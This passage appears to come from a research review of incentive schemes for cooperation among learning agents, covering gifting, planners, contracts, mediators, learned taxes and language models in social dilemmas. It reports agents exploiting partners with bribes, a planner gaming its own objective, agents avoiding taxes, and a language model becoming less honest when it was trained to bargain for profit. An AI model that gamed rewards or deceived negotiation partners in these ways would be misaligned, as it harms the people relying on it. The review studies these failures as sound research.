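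Each LIO agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive network. The incentive network takes in what the agent observes and what the others just did, and outputs a reward for each of them between zero and a fixed maximum. Write η₁ for the parameters of Agent 1's incentive network and G₂ for the gifts Agent 2 expects from it. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and Agent 2 updates its policy using its own rewards plus the gifts: θ₂′ = θ₂ + δ · ∂(V₂ + G₂)/∂θ₂.
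2. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
3. Agent 1 changes η₁ to increase V₁(θ₁′, θ₂′) − c · G₂, which is its own reward from the game in the second episode minus a charge for the gifts it made in the first.

The gradient for the third step is

(∂θ₂′/∂η₁) · (∂V₁/∂θ₂′) − c · ∂G₂/∂η₁.

The first factor is how changing the gifts alters what Agent 2 has just learned, and the second is how much Agent 1 gains from that effect. LOLA predicts the partner's learning step before it happens, whereas LIO waits for the actual step. When Yang and colleagues removed this wait, the giver earned less and gave away more than it needed to.

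In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Agent 1 pays Agent 2 g for each act of cooperation and h for each defection. Agent 2 then gains g − h − 1 by cooperating instead of defecting. Its cooperation is worth 2 to Agent 1, so every update to Agent 1's payments raises g and lowers h. Once g exceeds h by more than 1, Agent 2 learns to cooperate. Yang and colleagues used this argument to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation, and their agents came close to mutual cooperation in experiments with 20 runs.

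However, the proof leaves out the charge to the giver, and the experiment set c to zero. In Cleanup, c was 0.0001, so the giver lost one ten-thousandth of what the recipient received, and the rest was new reward. Yang and colleagues explain that a larger charge can drive the gifts to zero before either agent has learned what they do. Giving could still be worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma if the giver were charged the full amount, since a gift slightly above 1 brings cooperation worth 2. But smaller gifts reduce the giver's reward while the recipient still learns to defect, so a learner may never reach a gift large enough to work.

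Yang and colleagues also introduced the Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent must take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door and receive a reward of 10. The best possible total is 9. In the three-player version, two agents must pull the lever, which lowers the best total to 8. LIO agents came close to the best total in both versions, while independent learners ended with negative totals. Learners with an ordinary gift action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

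In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues trained pairs of agents on two small maps, with five runs of each method. One LIO agent learned to clean, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned more than ordinary learners or guilty agents, and almost as much as a pair under central control. This version was simpler than the original Cleanup because each agent could see the whole map and neither could fine the other.

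Yang and colleagues tested the apple collector with scripted partners at several points in training. For a while, it gave much more reward for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes it also rewarded misses, probably because its usual partner no longer missed and it had forgotten the difference. A new partner could have collected rewards by firing the beam and missing. More exploration in training would help, since the collector would keep seeing failed attempts.

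The basic method requires access to the partner's parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues built another version that estimates the partner's policy from its behaviour. It also solved both Escape Rooms, but more slowly. This version still requires access to the partner's observations and rewards, and it assumes that the partner learns by reinforcement. Recipients cannot refuse a gift, so every version also needs permission to add to the reward the partner learns from.

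When one LIO agent played the prisoner's dilemma with an ordinary learner, it exploited its partner by paying it to cooperate while defecting itself. Jackson and Wilkie analysed the same bribe. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such misuse.

In another version of the Escape Room, only one agent could reach the door and the other could only pull the lever. The pair came close to the best possible total reward, but the agent at the lever averaged less than zero even after gifts, when it could have earned zero by staying put. It had learned to pull the lever while the gifts were generous. It kept pulling after the other agent began giving it less than it lost by doing so, but only because it had largely stopped trying alternatives.

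The effect of payments is more likely to last if the game already has a good equilibrium. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses gifts during training to help self-interested agents reach the better equilibrium of a coordination game. No agent gains by leaving that equilibrium, even if the gifts stop. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the slope returns to −1 as soon as the payments end, so each agent does better by defecting.

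### Payments that adjust to the size of the rewards

A payment large enough to discourage defection may become too small if the game's rewards grow. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is multiplied by ten, the gain from defecting rises from 1 to 10, but LIO's gifts in that game can't exceed 3. MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, has the same problem. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, DRIVE, that calculates payments from the agents' rewards.

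After each step, an agent sends its reward to its neighbours if its result was at least as good as it had predicted. Each neighbour replies with its average reward so far minus the sender's reward. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own reward, so a negative difference raises its reward.

Suppose Agent 1 has always defected and Agent 2 has always cooperated. Agent 1 sends 3, and Agent 2, whose average is 0, replies with −3, which leaves Agent 1 with 0 and Agent 2 with 3. This swaps the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector, while the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection stay at 2 and 1. The slope in p is then 2 whatever the partner does, so cooperation is dominant.

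The complete swap depends on a history of exploitation, because adding the reply cancels the sender's own reward and leaves it with its neighbour's average. If Agent 2 has been earning 2 from mutual cooperation, Agent 1 receives about 2 when it first defects, the same as if it had cooperated. The penalty grows only as repeated defection lowers Agent 2's average. Altmann and colleagues chose averages so that one lucky outcome would not trigger a large transfer.

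Multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies the replies by ten, so the incentive to cooperate remains. Altmann and colleagues tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with 12. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 rounds of training, under four patterns of change: the rewards rose steadily to five times their original size, decayed to below 2% of their original size, jumped to ten times their original size and then increased in steps, or swung up and down.

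| | Rewards unchanged | Rewards changing |
|---|---|---|
| DRIVE | Among the best in every game | Stable, with brief dips when rewards swung close to zero |
| MATE | Level with DRIVE in the larger games, and slightly ahead in Harvest | Held up only in Harvest with steadily rising rewards |
| LIO | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but trailed DRIVE in the Coin Game | Held up only in the four-agent Coin Game |

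Altmann and colleagues also report that inequity aversion failed in the prisoner's dilemma, both before and after they rescaled the payoffs. They set β, the weight on guilt, to 0.05, which had worked best for Hughes and colleagues in grid worlds. With the payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma, guilt outweighs greed only if β exceeds 1/3, so 0.05 could not have worked at either scale. The result shows that the coefficients don't carry over from one game to another, but it is not evidence against inequity aversion with suitable coefficients.

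DRIVE depends on honest messages, though it doesn't need access to a partner's parameters. In the two-player game, a defector that sends no request keeps its 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. That 3 is more than the 2 it could earn from mutual cooperation, although Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent loses the benefits of the exchange. A neighbour could also exploit the exchange by reporting a very low average, because whatever it takes from the sender is added to its own reward. In a larger group, other honest neighbours can still penalise a defector, but only if it sends requests.

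### Reputation learned from experience and gossip

Methods based on reputation do not use payments. The proofs described earlier assume a fixed rule for deciding who is "good". *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents COOPER, a method in which agents have to learn such a rule from their rewards in the game.

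Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. One neural network updates the scores using gossip, meaning the scores shared by the agent's neighbours in a social network. A second network adjusts a partner's score after each encounter, based on their last two encounters. The policy uses the scores to choose an action. All three parts learn together, and no agent receives a bonus for having a good reputation.

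In the main experiment, ten agents met in random pairs, and each could give up 0.3 to give a partner 0.5. On a network where a few agents had many more links than the rest, they cooperated 72.6% of the time. Ordinary learners drifted to defection. Removing the gossip network noticeably reduced cooperation, and removing the direct-experience network prevented cooperation from emerging, because nothing connected the scores to what agents had done. In the Coin Game, the improvement over ordinary learning was only moderate.

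The result was sensitive to several changes:

| Change to the main experiment | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
| 30 agents | 39.8% |
| 60 agents | 33.6% |
| All scores start at 1 instead of 0 | 38% |
| Agents can manipulate their gossip | 47% |

Song and colleagues suggest that larger groups did worse because gossip had to pass through more links, about three on average with 60 agents compared with about 1.6 with ten. They trained every group for the same number of steps, so the larger groups might also have needed longer to learn.

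When all the agents were linked to one another, they learned an unusual rule: an agent tended to defect against a partner it had just cooperated with, and to cooperate with one it had just defected against. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation, worth 0.2 each, and mutual defection, worth nothing, so they earn half of what steady cooperation would bring.

Song and colleagues argue that this rule is an equilibrium because an agent that defects once and then returns to the rule gains nothing overall. But in the simplified rule they give, an agent's score depends only on what its partner did. A partner following the rule would therefore cooperate every second round even with a permanent defector, and the defector would earn 0.5 each time instead of 0.2. The learned reputation coordinates turn-taking between agents that follow the rule, but its simplified form doesn't protect them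 from a defector.

COOPER did better with partners that already had a reputation rule. Song and colleagues placed one COOPER agent among nine that defected unless a partner's reputation was high enough. It learned to cooperate until its reputation passed their threshold. The good scores it gave them then spread by gossip and led them to cooperate with one another. In a mixed group, it cooperated slightly less with agents that always cooperated, because they were easy to exploit.

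### What grid worlds add and leave out

Grid worlds test whether an incentive still works when cooperation takes several forms. Two problems appeared there that cannot arise in a matrix game. The same guilt term that led agents to divide the work in Cleanup did little in Harvest, and the apple collector paid for cleaning that never happened.

Their payoffs are also harder to interpret, because researchers have to estimate them from play. For a two-agent Harvest, Altmann and colleagues estimate that each agent earns about 0.3 per step if both cooperate. If one keeps stunning the other and harvests alone, it earns 0.9 and its victim loses 0.01, so exploitation yields a total of 0.89, against 0.6 for mutual cooperation. A method that maximised collective return in this world could therefore reward the attacker.

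Most of these experiments involve two to 12 agents, usually trained together with the same method. They provide little evidence about the unfamiliar partners discussed in the previous section, and almost none about partners that lie about their rewards to collect a payment.

The payments are also unusually simple. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that research on gifting has treated gifts as numbers added to a reward, not as transfers of resources that the recipient needs for its task. Outside a simulation, agents would have to give real resources, such as money or computing time, and could run out of them.

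## Central planners, contracts and mediators, tested on simulated agents and on people

In LIO and DRIVE, the agents set the incentives. A designer can instead train a separate program, called a planner, to set them. The planner does not play the game. It is trained to raise the group's total reward by observing what the agents do and adding to or subtracting from their individual rewards.

Training a planner is a two-level problem. At the lower level, the agents learn under the current payments, and at the upper level, the planner adjusts those payments based on how the agents respond. Ideally the agents would finish learning before the planner evaluated each set of payments, but then every small adjustment would require a full training run. Most methods therefore train both levels together, so the planner has to evaluate its payments using agents that are still adapting to them.

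### Looking one learning step ahead

Suppose a planner pays each agent v for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. The slope for each agent becomes v − 1, so a payment above 1 is enough to push both toward cooperation. But the agents' combined reward from the game is 2 + p + q, which doesn't contain v. A planner that follows the gradient of the current total with respect to v therefore gets zero and never changes the payment.

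Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, solved this by borrowing LOLA's look-ahead. After each agent takes one learning step of size η, the total becomes

2 + p + q + 2η(v − 1),

which has a slope of 2η in v. The planner therefore raises v even while it is below 1 and the agents are still learning to defect. In a general game, the planner's gradient is the sum over all agents of

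ηᵢ · (∂²Vᵢᵖ/∂θₚ∂θᵢ) · (∂V/∂θᵢ),

where θₚ stands for the planner's parameters, Vᵢᵖ for the payments agent i expects from the planner, and V for the group's total reward from the game. The first derivative measures how the payments change the direction in which agent i learns, and the second measures how much the group gains when agent i moves. A further term can charge the planner for large payments.

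Baumann and colleagues tested this on pairs of learners that each began with a 25% chance of cooperating. After 4,000 episodes they switched the planner off and let the agents learn for another 4,000. The table shows how often both agents cooperated, averaged over ten runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never any planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
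| After the planner stopped | 0.5% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation continued after the payments stopped only in Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Results in Chicken varied widely between runs. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in that game, so the 53.8% cooperation rate would probably have kept falling with more training.

The planner's methods changed as the agents learned. At first it rewarded cooperation, which was rare, so it gave out little in total. Once the agents mostly cooperated, it stopped rewarding them and penalized defection instead. The total penalties then shrank towards zero because there was hardly any defection left. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the agents went back to defecting without the planner.

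Two restrictions made the planner less effective. When it could only move reward between the agents, mutual cooperation fell to 91% in the prisoner's dilemma and to 69% in Stag Hunt, where results varied greatly between runs. Redistribution can't make mutual defection less attractive to both agents at once. When the planner had to estimate its gradient from sampled play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61%, and the planner paid out more than four times as much per round. The second restriction matters more for large problems, because exact gradients are available only in very simple games.

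### Planners for neural-network agents

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies the approach to agents with neural networks. Its method, MetaGrad, is a centralised version of LIO in which one planner sets all the payments. Like LIO, it needs either the agents' parameters and gradients or models fitted to their behaviour.

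The main test of MetaGrad was a five-agent Escape Room, in which two agents must pull the lever to let the other three out. The planner has to pay each lever-puller slightly more than 1, so the best possible total after payments is just under 26. MetaGrad reached that total, as well as the best total of about 40 with ten agents, five of them at the lever. In a two-agent version, it learned to pay the agent at the lever slightly more than 1 and the other agent nothing.

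A planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run had the same random seed as the search used to choose the planner's settings. As with gifts between agents, ordinary reinforcement learning does not account for the effect of a payment on later episodes.

*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) introduces a method of the same name that needs no access to the agents' parameters and makes no assumption about how they learn. The method records what the agents observed, did and earned. From this record it estimates, for each situation, which of an agent's actions would be best for the group and which would be best for that agent with payments included. Where the two differ, it changes the payments until the same action is best for both.

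This also helps IQ-Flow avoid needless payments. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, MetaGrad paid both the cleaner and the apple collector, while IQ-Flow learned not to pay the collector.

Guresti and colleagues reproduced MetaGrad's result with five agents in the Escape Room but not its result with ten. In their implementation, the larger group did about as badly as agents without payments. IQ-Flow reached the best total in both cases. In Cleanup, IQ-Flow's good runs matched agents trained on a shared reward, but performance became erratic late in training as the agents' policies drifted away from what the planner had learned. They stabilised it by restarting the agents from scratch every 1,000 episodes, which a planner in an open system could not do to agents that belong to other people.

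The researchers also froze a trained IQ-Flow planner and gave it new agents. The new agents learned faster and earned more than agents with a shared reward, so the planner's incentive rule was not tied to one group's learning history. But the frozen planner kept giving incentives, so the test doesn't show whether cooperation would have continued without them.

### Contracts that agents propose to one another

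In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) removed the planner and let the agents agree on payments themselves. One agent proposes a contract, and if all the others accept it, it applies for the rest of the episode.

The researchers wrote the conditions of each contract, and the agents chose only the amount. In Harvest, an agent pays the other agents up to 10 whenever it takes an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. In Cleanup, the other agents jointly pay an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removes. In a third world, Emergency Merge, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars where lanes join. The ambulance loses 100 for each step of delay and each car loses 1, so the ambulance can offer to pay cars to stay behind it.

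Ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to train contracting agents in simple games. It did less well in Cleanup with four or eight agents, because an agent can't judge a contract until everyone has learned how to behave under it, so a good contract may look worthless early in training. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore imposed contracts at random for the first nine tenths of training, so that the agents learned to play under all of them. They then froze that behaviour and trained the agents to propose and accept contracts.

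The tests used groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs of each method. In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, the two-stage method nearly always earned at least as much in total as a single controller that chose every agent's actions, and often far more. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separate selfish learners did best because the agents had so much room that they hardly got in each other's way. The controller had to search a much larger set of joint actions and often failed to find good ones, so beating it doesn't mean that contracts beat the best possible outcome.

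Consent was also easier to obtain in training than it would be under a real veto. In the second stage, acceptance depended on only two agents, sampled from those that had not made the proposal, even in the group of eight.

The agent that proposes a contract can keep almost all of the gain from it. A partner that refuses a contract in the prisoner's dilemma earns 1, so the proposer can demand a signing fee of almost 1 and keep nearly 3 of the total payoff of 4. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that the proposer takes the whole gain in equilibrium. Letting several agents propose contracts isn't a simple solution, because the equilibrium may then no longer have the highest total payoff. The researchers suggest limiting the size of transfers, but this may also lower the total.

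### Paying no more than necessary

In economics, a principal pays an agent to do a task and often sees only the result. Suppose effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the chance of success from 10% to 90%. If the principal could observe effort, it would pay 0.8 for it. If it sees only success or failure, it must pay at least 1 per success to make effort worthwhile, because effort raises the agent's chance of being paid by only 80 percentage points. An agent that makes the effort then receives 0.9 on average, which is 0.1 more than if the principal could observe effort.

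*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) combined this model with reinforcement learning. Its principal learns which actions to recommend to the agents in each situation, then calculates the smallest payments that make those actions worthwhile for them. Unlike the agents in the contract experiments above, the principal learns the conditions for payment as well as the amounts. When there are several agents, it sets the payments so that following its recommendation is each agent's best choice whatever the others do, which means the agents don't have to trust one another.

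Ivanov and colleagues tested the principal in a two-player Coin Game on a 49-square grid, where an agent earned 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of its partner's colour. In training, the principal had access to the agents' estimates of their future rewards. The researchers then fixed the principal's policy and trained new, independent agents under it. These agents followed its recommendations in about 80% to 90% of situations and earned nearly the highest possible total. The principal's payments came to just over 30% of that total.

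For comparison, they spread the same budget evenly by giving the agents a constant share of the group's reward. The total was much lower, because this scheme paid too much in some situations and too little in others. Targeting the payments therefore worked better, but the 30% figure may not carry over to harsher dilemmas. An agent in this game gives up only 0.2 when it leaves a coin for its partner, compared with 1 in the Coin Game described earlier.

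### Mediators that have to win consent

A mediator needs no money, but it works only if agents delegate to it. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained mediators alongside agents that could choose to use them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a "naive" mediator that simply maximised the combined reward of those who delegated was enough to produce cooperation. Both agents delegated about 96% of the time, and the mediator then cooperated for both.

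The naive mediator failed in larger groups. In a public goods game with three agents and a multiplier of 2, for example, two agents may delegate and have the mediator contribute for both. Compared with all three keeping their units, those two gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3. The third agent would gain only 1 by joining them, so it stays out.

Ivanov and colleagues added two constraints to the mediator's training. An agent that delegates must do at least as well as it would on its own, and an agent that stays out must do no better than if it had joined. In the example, the mediator satisfies both by contributing only 75% of the time when two agents delegate. This cuts the outsider's expected gain to 1, so the outsider no longer benefits from staying out. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time in this case.

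| Group reward, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Naive mediator | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Constrained mediator | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The graded response improves on the plan described with the proofs, under which all the other agents defect if one agent refuses to delegate. With 25 agents, the constrained mediator kept most of the benefit of cooperation even though agents refused to delegate in about 7% of decisions.

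Longer commitments also helped. In a version where three agents could invest half their savings in each of ten turns, the constrained mediator achieved 0.48 when agents could withdraw every turn and 0.99 when they committed for the whole game. An agent that commits for ten turns only needs to benefit on average, so it can accept a loss in some turns.

Ivanov and colleagues chose these games because their best outcome is obvious. The experiments show that a mediator can learn to win consent, but they don't test whether it can do so when it must also discover how to cooperate, as it would in Cleanup.

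### Learned taxes and how agents avoided them

Researchers have also used learned planners to design auctions and taxes, as reviewed in *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025). The best-known example is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021). Its simulated economy has four or ten agents that gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Some agents earn more than others from each house. Working lowers an agent's utility, and each extra coin adds less utility the more coins the agent already has.

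An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. Before each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and at the end of the year it divides the revenue equally among all the agents. It observes the agents' trades but not their skills. Neither the agents nor the planner learned reliably when Zheng and colleagues started training both at once, so they introduced the costs of work and the taxes gradually. They also exposed the agents to random tax rates before the planner began to learn.

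In a much simpler economy with 100 agents and one decision each, the planner reproduced the tax rates of a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In the full economy, it scored higher than that formula on the product of equality and productivity, by 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. One reason is that the formula ignores trade. When the tax rate on high incomes rose, the best builder bought fewer materials, so the poorer agents who sold them also lost income.

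High earners discovered that they could reduce their tax under the learned schedule by shifting income between years. Its rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low on the two brackets above that. As a simplified example, suppose the rate is zero up to 40 coins, 50% from 40 to 160 and 10% above 160. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 120 in total. If it earns all 320 coins in one year and nothing in the other, it pays only 76. Agents didn't shift income this way under a schedule modelled on US federal taxes, where rates rise with income and uneven earnings are therefore taxed more. Despite the avoidance, the learned taxes produced the higher score.

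Yang and colleagues later rebuilt the AI Economist on a smaller map and compared it with MetaGrad, using four runs of each. MetaGrad beat the US schedule, but the rebuilt AI Economist did not. They note that hard-to-tune training settings may have hurt its performance, but the original advantage clearly depends on such details.

Early in training, MetaGrad also exploited its own objective by taxing skilled agents so heavily that incomes became nearly equal. This raised the score at once because the agents had not yet changed how much they worked. Productivity then collapsed, and it recovered only after the planner learned to lower taxes. A planner that looks only one learning step ahead can easily make this mistake if the agents respond slowly.

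This economy is useful for studying two-level training, but Yang and colleagues point out that nobody has shown it to be a social dilemma. Agents earn something whatever the tax rate, so the planner always receives some feedback. In Cleanup or the Escape Room, by contrast, payments slightly too small may change nothing that the planner can observe.

### A redistribution rule that people voted for

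Reward-maximising programs may be poor stand-ins for people. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) tested a learned rule on groups of four people recruited online, who could each earn up to £8. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them.

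Koster and colleagues compared the learned rule with three others. Suppose the players start with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute everything, so that the fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6:

- The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally, so each player gets 6.4. A contributed coin returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it, which makes this an ordinary public goods game.
- The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for each coin contributed. The rich player gets 16 and the others get 3.2 each. Contributing always pays, so the dilemma disappears, but inequality remains.
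- The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins that they contributed. Each again gets 6.4, so the rich player would do better to keep its 10 coins. In the experiments, rich players contributed less under this rule when the others had less.

To train their own rule, Koster and colleagues collected about 4,000 records of people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate those players. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. New participants played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, and voted for the one they wanted to play again for money. Each rule's chance of being used equaled its share of the group's votes, so nobody had a reason to vote strategically.

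| Rival to the learned rule | Votes for the learned rule | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 1,744 |
| Rule trained on reward-maximising agents | 57.2% | 736 |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% | 244 |

The learned rule redistributes much as the liberal egalitarian one does, but it penalizes free-riding by returning almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. In the most unequal groups, it received 47.4% of the votes and had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule.

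The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They responded less than the learned rule did to players' contributions, and they gave poorer players too little credit for generous ones.

The imitations predicted real people fairly well. In a tournament they played among many possible rules, the liberal egalitarian rule came out as the strongest rival, and it was also the hardest of the three to beat in the real votes. The reward-maximising agents predicted people less well. The rule trained on them gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, presumably because those players held most of the votes. Under that rule, real rich players quickly stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. But when all players started with the same number of coins, the two learned rules were about equally popular.

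This is a reason to be cautious about studies like *The AI Economist* that model people as reward-maximisers. Simulated agents may be adequate when everyone is in the same position, but taxes are interesting mainly because people's circumstances differ.

The experiment also has limits. Players learned the rules by experience and didn't know whether a program or a person had divided the fund. They lived in the UK and the US, played for 20 to 30 minutes, and could not leave their group or hide their coins.

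### Who sets the goal, and what the planner must see

Most of these planners maximise the sum of rewards, which can require sacrificing one agent's reward. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev built a two-player game in which the total is 5 if the second player gives up its entire reward and 4 if both cooperate. The naive mediator chose the first outcome, so the second player refused to delegate and both players defected. With the constraints, the mediator mixed the two outcomes, both players delegated, and the total was about 4.35. The second player was protected because it could refuse to delegate, which agents can't do under a planner that imposes taxes or fines.

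Other goals also favour some agents over others. In *The AI Economist*, the Saez formula always beat the US schedule when the goal was utility weighted towards poorer agents, but the US schedule often won when the goal was equality multiplied by productivity. Koster and colleagues avoided choosing a formula by letting participants vote, but they acknowledge that a majority can then take from a minority. In their own game, the three poorer players always had enough votes to form a majority.

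These methods also differ in how much information the planner needs. The rule that Koster and colleagues trained used only each player's coins and contributions in the current round. Participants found it more predictable than the rule trained on reward-maximisers. The Harvest contract requires much more information, since someone has to count the apples around each one that an agent takes. IQ-Flow needs every agent's reward, which an agent's owner may have reason to misreport if payments depend on it.

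None of these experiments includes the cost of enforcement. The simulations change the agents' rewards directly, so an agent can't break a contract or evade a fine, and Koster and colleagues controlled the common fund themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation raises the total from 2 to 4, so a planner that costs more than 2 per round to run would leave the group worse off. Checking only one round in ten could reduce that cost, but the fine for defection would then have to exceed 10, which is what an agent earns in five rounds of cooperation.

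## Language models trained against one another

Most of the learning agents described so far began as untrained networks. A language model, by contrast, has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, and its developer has then trained it to follow instructions and be helpful, a stage called post-training. Such a model often cooperates in a social dilemma before receiving any reward there. Piche and colleagues studied whether this tendency to cooperate survives when models learn from their own rewards, and whether Advantage Alignment, the shaping method described earlier, gives better results.

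### Three games for pairs of models

Each game lasted ten rounds. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma, each agent received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 5 and its partner 0. The instructions called the actions A and B and never named the game, which made it harder for a model to rely on text about the prisoner's dilemma in its training data.

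In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to an agent, and both agents know all the values. They propose at the same time how many of each item they want. If the proposals exceed the supply, each agent receives items in proportion to its proposal. The agents earn an average of 127.5 each per round if they leave each item to whoever values it more and split the rest equally, and 82.5 if they both claim everything.

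Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. Each round has four steps:

1. Each agent privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. Neither agent can tell from its own hand which of the two it is.
2. Each agent sends the other one message in ordinary language. They take turns at speaking first.
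3. Both propose at the same time how many coins to take, and the splitting rule from Split No-Comm applies.
4. Both see the hands and the proposals before the next round, so any lie comes to light at once.

The pair does best if both agents reveal their hands and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins. That agent gets 100 and the other gets nothing, but each has the winning hand half the time, so each averages 50 per round. If both always claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

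In this game, an agent with the losing hand gains only 5 by claiming all the coins, while its partner loses 50. The reciprocity threshold is therefore one tenth, compared with one half in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, so even a weak tendency to return favours should be enough to sustain cooperation.

### Ordinary training removes the cooperative habit

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each playing against itself and learning only from its own reward. All of them became greedy in all three games. Randomizing the length of the games made no difference to training, so the greed does not seem to come from knowing when a game will end.

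The models' initial tendency to cooperate was clearest in the prisoner's dilemma, where every model began above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the other games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing. The Llama and Gemma models started with little cooperation and low rewards, and moved directly to greedy play.

In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents honestly told each other their hands, and then each claimed all the coins. They probably stayed honest only because lying gained them nothing, since their partner would claim every coin whatever they said.

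*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies a bargaining game in which a buyer and a seller, each with a private price limit, exchange offers and messages. Both get nothing if they fail to agree in time. Untrained models often misled their partners about these limits, but this did not get them better deals. Training the model Qwen3-8B on its own profit made it a stronger bargainer but, as rated by another language model, less honest. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, prices favoured the seller and the pair's total gain fell below that of untrained models. A deal at any price yields the same total gain, so the loss came from deals the agents failed to reach.

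### Adapting Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment requires an estimate of how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. Methods for small networks usually train a second network to predict this, but such predictions are often unreliable for language models. A common alternative is to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare their rewards. In a long game, however, every exchange creates new prompts, and sampling several answers to each one quickly takes too much computation.

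Piche and colleagues instead ran groups of complete games from the same random seed, so the agents got the same hands in the same order in each game of a group. They took an agent's reward from a given round onwards and subtracted the average for the same rounds in the other games of the group. This removes much of the effect of luck. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy agent playing another greedy agent earns 365 if it gets the winning hand in seven of ten rounds, but only 185 if it gets it in three.

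In half of the games, the agent's partner was a stored earlier version of itself. The researchers trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the unchanged original model, so that each stored version took up little space. One training run on Trust-and-Split took about 48 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

The strength of the shaping term, β, also had to be chosen carefully. The method behaved like ordinary training when β was too small, and when it was too large, agents could increase the term by doing badly themselves, because the product of a bad result for the agent and a bad result for its partner is positive. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed, which ranged from 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma to 2 in Trust-and-Split.

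### Results with different partners

The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with eight training runs per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to cooperate with each other and with an unconditional cooperator, and against a permanent defector they lost only the first round. The table gives average rewards per round in the other two games, with the first agent's reward first. "Trained" means trained with Advantage Alignment.

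| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator, cooperator | 127.5, 127.5 | 49.9, 49.9 |
| Cooperator, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Trained, trained | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Trained, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Trained, cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The cooperators and greedy agents in Split No-Comm followed fixed rules. Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so Piche and colleagues trained both types of agent for it. They trained the greedy agents on their own reward and the cooperators on the sum of both agents' rewards.

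The trained agents lost little to greedy partners. In one recorded game of Trust-and-Split, an agent claimed the coins after its partner had done so, then went back to cooperating once the partner did. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced similar behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma but not robust cooperation in the other two games.

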